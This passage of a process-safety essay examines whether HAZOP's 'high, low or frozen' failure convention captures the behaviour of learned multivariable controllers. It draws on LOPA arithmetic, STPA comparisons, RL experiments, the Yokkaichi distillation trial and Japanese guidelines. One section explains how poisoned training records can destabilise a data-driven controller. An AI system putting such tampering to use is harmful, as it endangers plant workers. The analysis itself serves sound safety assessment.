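In the third row, neither output is high, low or frozen. Both valves are near the middle of their range and moved in response to the controller's signals. On a real reactor, the rate would change as the temperature rose, because the reaction would speed up and the coolant would remove more heat.

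The best defence of the convention draws on the last row. A HAZOP records causes in order to find consequences, and a team that wrote "coolant output low" has already considered the reactor overheating more than three times as fast as it does after the learned controller's two small moves. Suppose a separate trip closes the feed and opens the coolant when the temperature has risen 20 K. It acts after about eight minutes if the coolant valve is closed, and after about 28 minutes if the learned controller makes its two small moves. A trip that is fast enough for the recorded row is therefore fast enough for this mistake too, and the team did not need to know anything about machine learning to cover it.

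Much of the simple hardware is also still there. The valves still cannot open beyond 100 per cent, and their springs still move them when the air fails. Engineers can add narrower limits outside the learned controller. If the feed valve cannot open beyond 60 per cent and the coolant valve cannot close below 40 per cent, the most heat that the two can leave in the reactor is

60 / 50 − 40 / 60 = 0.53 MW

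which warms it by 1.3 K a minute. This holds for any pair of outputs, right or wrong, as long as the feed and coolant themselves do not change. The limits have a cost, because a reactor that is starting up may need less coolant than 40 per cent.

A worksheet row also contains a cause, which companies use to estimate a frequency and choose safeguards. A technician who reads "Coolant output low" will look for a faulty transmitter, controller or valve. If a learned controller had set the output low because it misread a pattern in its inputs, the technician would find nothing wrong, and the controller would make the same mistake the next time the pattern appeared.

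The frequency could be quite different too. A LOPA team would normally assume that the coolant loop fails dangerously once in ten years. For the learned controller,

frequency = how often the misleading pattern appears × chance of a wrong response

If the pattern appears six times a year and the controller responds wrongly one time in ten, the frequency of wrong responses is 0.6 a year, six times the usual figure.

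The row may also take credit for an alarm that does not sound. Suppose it relies on a low-flow alarm on the coolant, set at half the normal flow, with a 0.1 probability that the operator fails to act in time. When the coolant valve closes, the alarm sounds. At 52 per cent open, the flow is still 87 per cent of normal and the alarm stays silent. If the separate trip has a 0.01 probability of failing, the two estimates are

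recorded row: 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year

learned controller: 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006 a year

The first is once in 10,000 years and the second is about once in 170. The figures are illustrative, but they show that a row can describe a worse consequence than the learned controller's mistake and still understate the risk by a factor of 60. A high-temperature alarm with its own sensor would reduce the difference, because it responds to the reactor's temperature, not the coolant flow.

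A temperature reading stuck 4 K low could produce the same two valve positions. An alarm on that transmitter would not sound, like the separator's level alarm.

### How HAZOP's defenders answer

HAZOP does not require a cause to be a broken part. A team considering "more temperature" in the reactor can record "controller raises feed and reduces coolant together" as a cause. Leveson accepts part of this point, calling HAZOP very powerful and noting that it looks at deviations as well as failures. On this view, recording control loop failure as "high, low or frozen" is a habit that teams can drop without replacing the method.

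Crawley makes the broadest case for adapting HAZOP, arguing that it is limited only by its users' imagination. In one of Crawley's examples, engineers could not explain why a water tank on an offshore platform had collapsed until they went through the drawings with HAZOP guide words. The feed had roughly doubled over five years, and operators had come to rely on the overflow to control the level. When the feed stopped during an upset, water trapped in the vent line kept air out, and the tank collapsed under vacuum. Yet Crawley thinks a HAZOP done beforehand would probably have missed the hazard.

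The consultancy Primatech recommends adding "global nodes", extra sections of the worksheet, for causes that affect several parts of a plant, such as a site-wide power failure. A team could give a multivariable controller its own global node and consider its outputs together. The team could record combined moves there, but would still need a way to work out which ones the controller might make. Primatech's training slides still list dependent failures, multiple failures and the restriction to "departures from design intent" among the weaknesses of current methods.

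*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) adapts HAZOP to systems with learned components and applies it at several system levels. It leaves System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), Leveson's alternative to HAZOP, to future work.

STPA starts with the losses people want to prevent and a diagram of who or what controls the plant. For each control action, the analyst asks whether it could be dangerous if taken, not taken, taken at the wrong time or in the wrong order, stopped too soon or continued too long. An entry for the reactor might be "controller raises the feed while reducing the coolant when the catalyst is fresh". This names both outputs and the condition that makes them dangerous, and it applies even if neither output has failed.

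Crowley, who supports the approach, says that many of its prompts are the same as those in a traditional HAZOP of a batch process. Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues (2023) applied both methods to a fleet of automated vehicles that move containers at a port, and found mostly similar hazards with each. One basic difference was that a HAZOP team looks for departures from the intended design and so assumes that the design itself is safe, while an STPA team can question a system that is working as intended. They also found STPA harder to learn, and could not say whether either method was better overall.

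Leveson cites a comparison from 2022 that favours STPA more clearly. An experienced team's HAZOP of the carbon dioxide removal system at a fertiliser plant led to 436 actions, but the plant had a hydrogen fire after it started up. The team had missed the need to cut off a supply of seal gas when another part of the plant tripped, which contributed to the fire. An STPA team that knew nothing about the fire then studied the same design information and found the causes with fewer than half the people and in less than half the time.

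This comparison is stronger than most because the STPA team did not know about the fire. Leveson criticises many of the others for using inexperienced STPA teams or very simple systems. But the researchers chose a plant where HAZOP had already missed the cause of an incident, so HAZOP could not have outperformed STPA on that incident. A fairer test would also include incidents that a HAZOP had predicted and check whether STPA found those too. Neither this comparison nor the one at the port involved a learned controller on a process plant.

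## Experiments and plant trials with learned controllers

To test how a learned controller with several outputs fails, researchers could freeze one of its sensors and record where every valve goes. None of the reinforcement-learning experiments described below did this. They changed the feed or the plant, or added random noise to the readings, often with a controller that had a single output. They can show how a controller goes wrong when nothing is broken, but much less about several valves moving together.

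### Unfamiliar conditions in a stirred reactor

A continuous stirred-tank reactor is a mixed vessel with a steady flow in and out. Researchers often simulate one because its reaction gives off heat and speeds up as it gets hotter, which makes the reactor hard to control.

*PC-Gym* (2024) provides simulated plants for comparing controllers. In one experiment, researchers compared two learned controllers, trained with the reinforcement-learning algorithms SAC and DDPG, with an "oracle", a controller that has an exact model of the plant. Each learned controller had one output, the coolant temperature. The researchers first raised the feed temperature from 350 to 363 K, a disturbance of the kind used in training. The SAC controller responded strongly, while the DDPG controller was more cautious and corrected the disturbance less well.

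When a disturbance fell outside the training range, the ranking reversed. The SAC controller overreacted and the reactor temperature spiked, while the DDPG controller did better because it was more cautious. An engineer who had tested both only within the training range would have chosen the wrong one. In worksheet terms, the SAC controller's fault was making too large a move in response to correct readings.

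Bloor, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes*, compared an ordinary PID controller, a purely learned controller and one that combined a learned part with a PID layer on a stirred reactor. A PID controller responds to the error, its integral and its rate of change. The feed then changed in a way none of the controllers could measure. The purely learned controller failed to hold the setpoint either before or after the change, while the combined one coped.

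The PID layer's integral action probably explains much of the difference. A fixed learned rule without memory gives the same output whenever it receives the same readings, so it can settle away from the setpoint. A PID layer may therefore make a learned controller more accurate, but it may also make the controller's response to a stuck sensor more like "high" or "low".

In an older experiment, reported in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Process Control* (2020), the researchers doubled the plant's process gain after a learned controller with one output had settled on a working rule. Process gain is how far the measurement moves for a given change in output. The rule stopped working at once, and the controller took about 400 seconds to learn a new one. That could be too slow for the separator in the earlier examples, which loses its liquid in three minutes if the outlet valve opens fully.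 An ordinary controller might need no adjustment. If its tuning leaves a gain margin of three, the loop stays stable until the process gain triples.

### Learned control with a PID controller alongside

*Specialized Deep Residual Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning-Based Controller* (2023) used the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that has served as a standard test since the 1990s. The controller had one output, which it calculated as

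output = PID contribution + learned contribution

The study compared this combination with each part on its own, using disturbances of 65 and 70 per cent. The PID controller alone reacted late. The learned controller alone could not restore the normal flow after the 70 per cent disturbance. In the combined version, the learned part took over completely from the PID controller at 65 per cent. At 70 per cent, the PID controller contributed again to make up the shortfall.

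The combined controller also had the best average return (total reward per run) over ten runs. This average cannot show whether an output went to a limit, stayed still or settled at a wrong value. A valve that opens fully for a moment can reduce the return as much as one that is slightly wrong for an hour.

Adding two contributions could also hide a fault. If the learned part adds 20 per cent too much, the PID part can subtract 20 per cent and leave the valve where it should be. An operator watching only the valve would notice nothing until the PID part reached its limit and could no longer compensate. A team studying such a controller would need to consider each contribution as well as the total.

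### Noisy and frozen readings

*Comparison of Model Predictive and Reinforcement Learning Methods for Fault Tolerant Control* (2020) added random noise to sensor readings and found reinforcement learning more robust than MPC. The paper's explanation is that a learned rule reflects many earlier measurements, so random variations have little influence on it.

That advantage does not extend to a biased sensor. If readings have a constant bias b and random noise of size σ, the typical error in the average of n independent readings is

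√(b² + σ²/n)

Averaging 100 readings reduces 2 K of noise to 0.2 K but leaves a 4 K bias unchanged. The study's results are also performance scores, so they do not show what values the controller outputs took.

A design from 2026 makes it possible to work out what a frozen sensor would do. *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a function f that calculates the best output u from the measurements y. An ordinary proportional-integral controller then holds the following quantity at zero:

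c = u − f(y)

The study tested this on a stirred reactor whose feed temperature varied randomly around 66 degrees, with a standard deviation of about 2.8. It did not test a failed sensor, but the formula shows what effect one would have. An ordinary loop with a stuck reading would move its output to a limit. Here the output u is part of c, so the controller can bring c to zero by moving u to f(y), and then it stops, provided f(y) is within the valve's range.

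Suppose that near normal operation

f(y) = 50 + 2y₁ − 3y₂

where y₁ and y₂ are departures from normal. If both readings freeze, the output moves to one value and stays there, which a worksheet could call "frozen". If only y₁ sticks, 4 units above its true value, the output is initially 8 per cent too high but keeps responding to y₂. None of the three entries fits that. With several outputs, each would go to its own wrong value, as the theoretical case predicts, but this is a calculation and not an observation.

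The same study proposes adjusting f on the running plant, using recorded measurements and outputs. If a sensor is stuck during this adjustment, its false readings become training data. The controller could then keep responding wrongly after a technician repairs the sensor.

### Tampered training records

*Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (2026) simulated an attacker who alters the records used to design a controller. The plant was a batch reactor model with four states and two inputs:

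x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k)

The designer does not know A or B, so calculates a matrix K from 15 recorded samples. K sets both inputs from the four states (u = Kx). It is a learned controller because it comes from data, though it is much simpler than a neural network. The natural comparison is a K calculated from the true records, which the method is designed to make stable.

The attacker does not know A or B either, but adds a false component to the recorded states. Its growth depends on the matrix A − 2I, where I is the identity matrix. This implies that the altered records look as if they came from a plant with A − 2I in place of A. The designer chooses K to stabilise that false plant, but the real plant behaves as

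A + BK = (A − 2I + BK) + 2I

The eigenvalues of these matrices are the factors by which different parts of a disturbance grow or shrink at each step. The designer keeps the size of every eigenvalue below 1. On the real plant, each one is larger by exactly 2 (an apparent 0.3 is really 2.3, for example), so all of them have a size above 1 and every part of the disturbance grows.

The two inputs grow with the disturbance. The model doesn't limit them, but real valves would soon reach their limits. "High" and "low" would then describe where each valve went, but not that the two had moved together.

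This attack should also be fairly easy to detect, probably by checking the range of the records. With the reactor's published figures, the false component eventually grows by about 58 per cent a sample, or several hundredfold over 15 samples. *Process Resilience under Optimal Data Injection Attacks* (2025) calls for systematic study of false data in data-driven control, because these controllers depend more heavily on the integrity of their data.

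### AI that changes setpoints

Some work in 2026 uses language models as supervisors above ordinary loops. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) describes a simulated stirred reactor with three PID loops. After a fault, the language model proposes setpoints for temperature, level and inlet flow. In one fault, a worn pump removes less liquid, so the level drifts. The tutorial points out that a setpoint can be numerically valid but impossible for the plant to reach.

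For example, suppose the worn pump can remove only 30 m³ an hour from a vessel with a surface area of 4 m². The AI leaves the inlet flow at 40 m³ an hour and asks for a normal level. Each setpoint is within its range, but together they are impossible. The level rises at

(40 − 30) / 4 = 2.5 metres an hour

and the level controller raises its output to 100 per cent. A worksheet would record "output high", although the level controller is working and the remedy is to reduce the inflow.

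*Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (2026) also gives the AI a supervisory role, and *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026) places a safety gate between the AI and the plant. In the pump example, a gate that checked each setpoint only against its own range would approve all three. To catch the problem, it would have to check whether the plant could reach all three together.

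### Two valves at Yokkaichi

The best-documented plant trial took place at a chemical works in Yokkaichi, Japan, formerly owned by JSR and now by ENEOS Materials. A distillation column there purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. According to *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Control Global article sponsored by the control-system maker Yokogawa, operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Conventional control had not managed to do both.

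Yokogawa's learned controller sets both valves directly. It reached that stage gradually:

| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| August 2020 | The project begins |
| March 2021 | A government record describes an advisory system, with operators judging each proposed setting |
| Before direct control | Operators review the controller's proposals for six months and enter those they accept |
| 17 January to 21 February 2022 | The controller runs the valves for 35 days, or 840 hours |
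| April 2022 | A new version starts after a maintenance shutdown |
| March 2023 | ENEOS Materials formally adopts the controller |
| 2026 | The company reports more than four years of operation |

Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* says that the controller learned its rule in about 30 trials on a simulator. Yokogawa (2022) explains that the team then checked the controller against past operating data, including how it would have acted when problems occurred. The check was useful but limited. It could show which settings the controller would have chosen, but not how the column would have responded to them, because the data recorded the column's response to the operators' settings.

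During the 35 days, operators never took over and the column made no off-specification product. At their former pace, the operators would have adjusted the valves about 3,360 times in that period. Over the following year, the controller handled seasonal temperature changes of about 40°C and used about 40 per cent less steam than manual control.

The outputs had rule-based limits, and the existing alarms and interlocks stayed active. According to a case record from Japan's Fire and Disaster Management Agency, the limits match the equipment's safe operating range. The published accounts do not give the limit values, so an outsider cannot calculate the worst combination of valve positions. That calculation was possible for the reactor in the previous section.

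Operators can switch the controller off and return to the ordinary control system. Since that system could not manage these valves automatically, operators would presumably have to set them by hand again. Under the old routine, they left both valves still for about 15 minutes at a time, so the column could evidently tolerate short freezes under normal conditions. But operators who have not controlled it by hand for four years may find a longer interruption harder to handle.

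In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff recall several phone calls during the 35 days from operators asking whether they could stop the AI controller, which was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. One employee says that a person cannot operate the two valves at the same time, but the controller can. These calls are field evidence that people can struggle to tell a good combined move from a fault. The operators have since become comfortable with the controller, which reduces needless interruptions but could also make them slower to question a wrong move.

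The accounts seem to disagree about what happened after the maintenance shutdown. Yokogawa (2023) says that the same control model could remain in use after modifications to the plant, while the later account says that a new, more stable version started in April 2022. Both could be true if the old model still worked but the team replaced it, or if the statements refer to different shutdowns. A year's operation with one fixed model is better evidence of robustness than a year that includes a replacement.

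### Four years without a reported failure

ENEOS Materials reports no model-related problems in more than four years. If dangerous failures happen at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in T years is

e^(−λT)

This falls to 5 per cent when λT is about 3. A period without failures therefore rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates above 3/T:

| Time without a failure | Highest rate still plausible |
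|---|---|
| 35 days | 31 a year |
| 4 years | 0.75 a year |
| 30 years | 0.1 a year |

It would take 30 years to support the rate of 0.1 failures a year that safety engineers commonly assume for an ordinary loop. The real rate at Yokkaichi may be far lower than 0.75 a year, but four years on one column is not enough to establish that.

A run without failures also gives little evidence of what a failure would look like. At the rate Anyakora recorded for transmitters on clean fluids, one transmitter would have had one or two faults in four years. The controller may therefore have received false readings, but the published accounts describe none and do not show how the valves responded. A HAZOP team would learn more from a trace of both valves during one transmitter fault than from another year of good production figures.

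### HAZOP in Japan's guidelines for plant AI

The Yokkaichi project was one of the worked examples for the *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, 2021). These Japanese government guidelines base a learned component's required safety level on the harm a wrong output could cause and how easily people could prevent it. For example, if a wrong output could cause a very minor injury, a component that only gives operators supplementary information needs a low level. For the same risk of injury, a component that acts directly needs a full assessment of the plant's safety functions, unless the people at risk could easily avoid the injury.

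The required level can drop by one step if a separate mechanism, designed by established safety methods, constantly monitors the component and limits or overrides its output. The guidelines also prohibit giving a learned component any safety function at safety integrity level (SIL) 2 or above, on a scale of 1 to 4.

If an existing HAZOP found that the learned component neither causes a dangerous scenario nor helps one to spread, the company can use the simpler assessment. The result then depends on which failures the HAZOP team considered. A team that examined each valve as high, low or frozen, and found every case harmless, could miss a dangerous combination and so set the level too low. The guidelines offer some protection, because a company cannot rely on risk assessment results it cannot adequately justify.

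Another system that adjusts a plant directly comes from the oil company ENEOS Corporation and the AI company Preferred Networks. Its requirements include a warning, "this is an unknown field", when conditions are outside its training range. Such a warning might have helped in the *PC-Gym* experiment. It would be less useful if a temperature reading were stuck 4 K low, because the false value could resemble those seen in training.

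### A HAZOP for learned components

*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* extends the questions to how engineers build and train a component. Its method, HILLS, divides the study into three levels. The last column of the table shows an example of each level for the learned reactor controller from the previous section.

| Level | What the team examines | Example from the paper | Possible entry for the reactor |
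|---|---|---|---|
| System | Hardware, software and data links | No data from the camera, so the vehicle follows an erratic path | No temperature reading, so both valves move wrongly |
| Machine-learning lifecycle | Data collection, labelling, settings and deployment | Wrong labels make the component less accurate | The records contain no fresh catalyst with the new feed |
| Inside the model | Layers of a neural network, or groups of layers | A group of layers extracts the wrong features from an image | The network treats a feed change as an ageing catalyst |

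Some guide words have new meanings. "Less" refers to too little data instead of too little water, and "part of" refers to an incomplete structure, definition or setting. The method also adds the guide words "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "perturbed" and "incapable". "Perturbed" covers data that an attacker has altered, as in the batch reactor experiment, and "incapable" covers data that no one can label.

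The case study is an underwater vehicle that has to find and enter a dock. The paper examines only the part that recognises objects in camera images. The wider project also used reinforcement learning to plan the vehicle's movements, which is closer to process control, but the authors left this out for lack of space. They also suggest linking causes across the levels with a network of probabilities, but the probabilities in their example are illustrative.

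The paper states that machine learning makes conventional methods obsolete, including CHAZOP and a similar method for programmable electronic systems. Its own example does not support so strong a claim. At the system level, the example largely follows ordinary HAZOP, and a CHAZOP team would also ask about "no data from sensor". The Yokkaichi controller works through a conventional control system, whose power supplies, output cards and communications can still fail. Chambers (2025), in slides from HSE's Science Division, makes the more moderate claim that HAZOP was designed for conventional systems and may not adequately cover the new risks of AI.

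The paper contains no example from a process plant, and it is unclear whether anyone has since tried HILLS or a successor on one. A team that did would have to add questions about combined outputs, because the new guide words help find bad data and unsuitable settings but do not cover which valves will move together.

### How the results compare with the theoretical case

The experiments most clearly support the theoretical claim that a controller can act wrongly even when nothing has failed. The SAC controller on the stirred reactor caused a temperature spike although its readings were correct and its output was working. There is much less support for the prediction that several outputs will settle together at plausible but wrong values. The closest experimental result, from Bloor and colleagues, is a controller that failed to hold its setpoint, but that controller had not received a false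 reading.

The Yokkaichi trial conflicts with a pessimistic reading of the theory. The controller coped with changes in weather and feed, and the engineers sent it back for more training if they found its behaviour hard to explain. They could not check every combination of readings this way, but they could reject a rule that moved a valve in a direction that made no sense to them.

Several of these designs also keep conventional parts around the learned controller, whereas the theoretical case assumes it works largely on its own. A PID layer restores integral action, fixed limits restrict the valves, and a supervisor that only changes setpoints leaves the ordinary loops in place. These parts bring back some of the failures described by "high, low or frozen". A HAZOP team therefore needs to know how the learned controller connects to the rest of the control system, as well as how it was trained.
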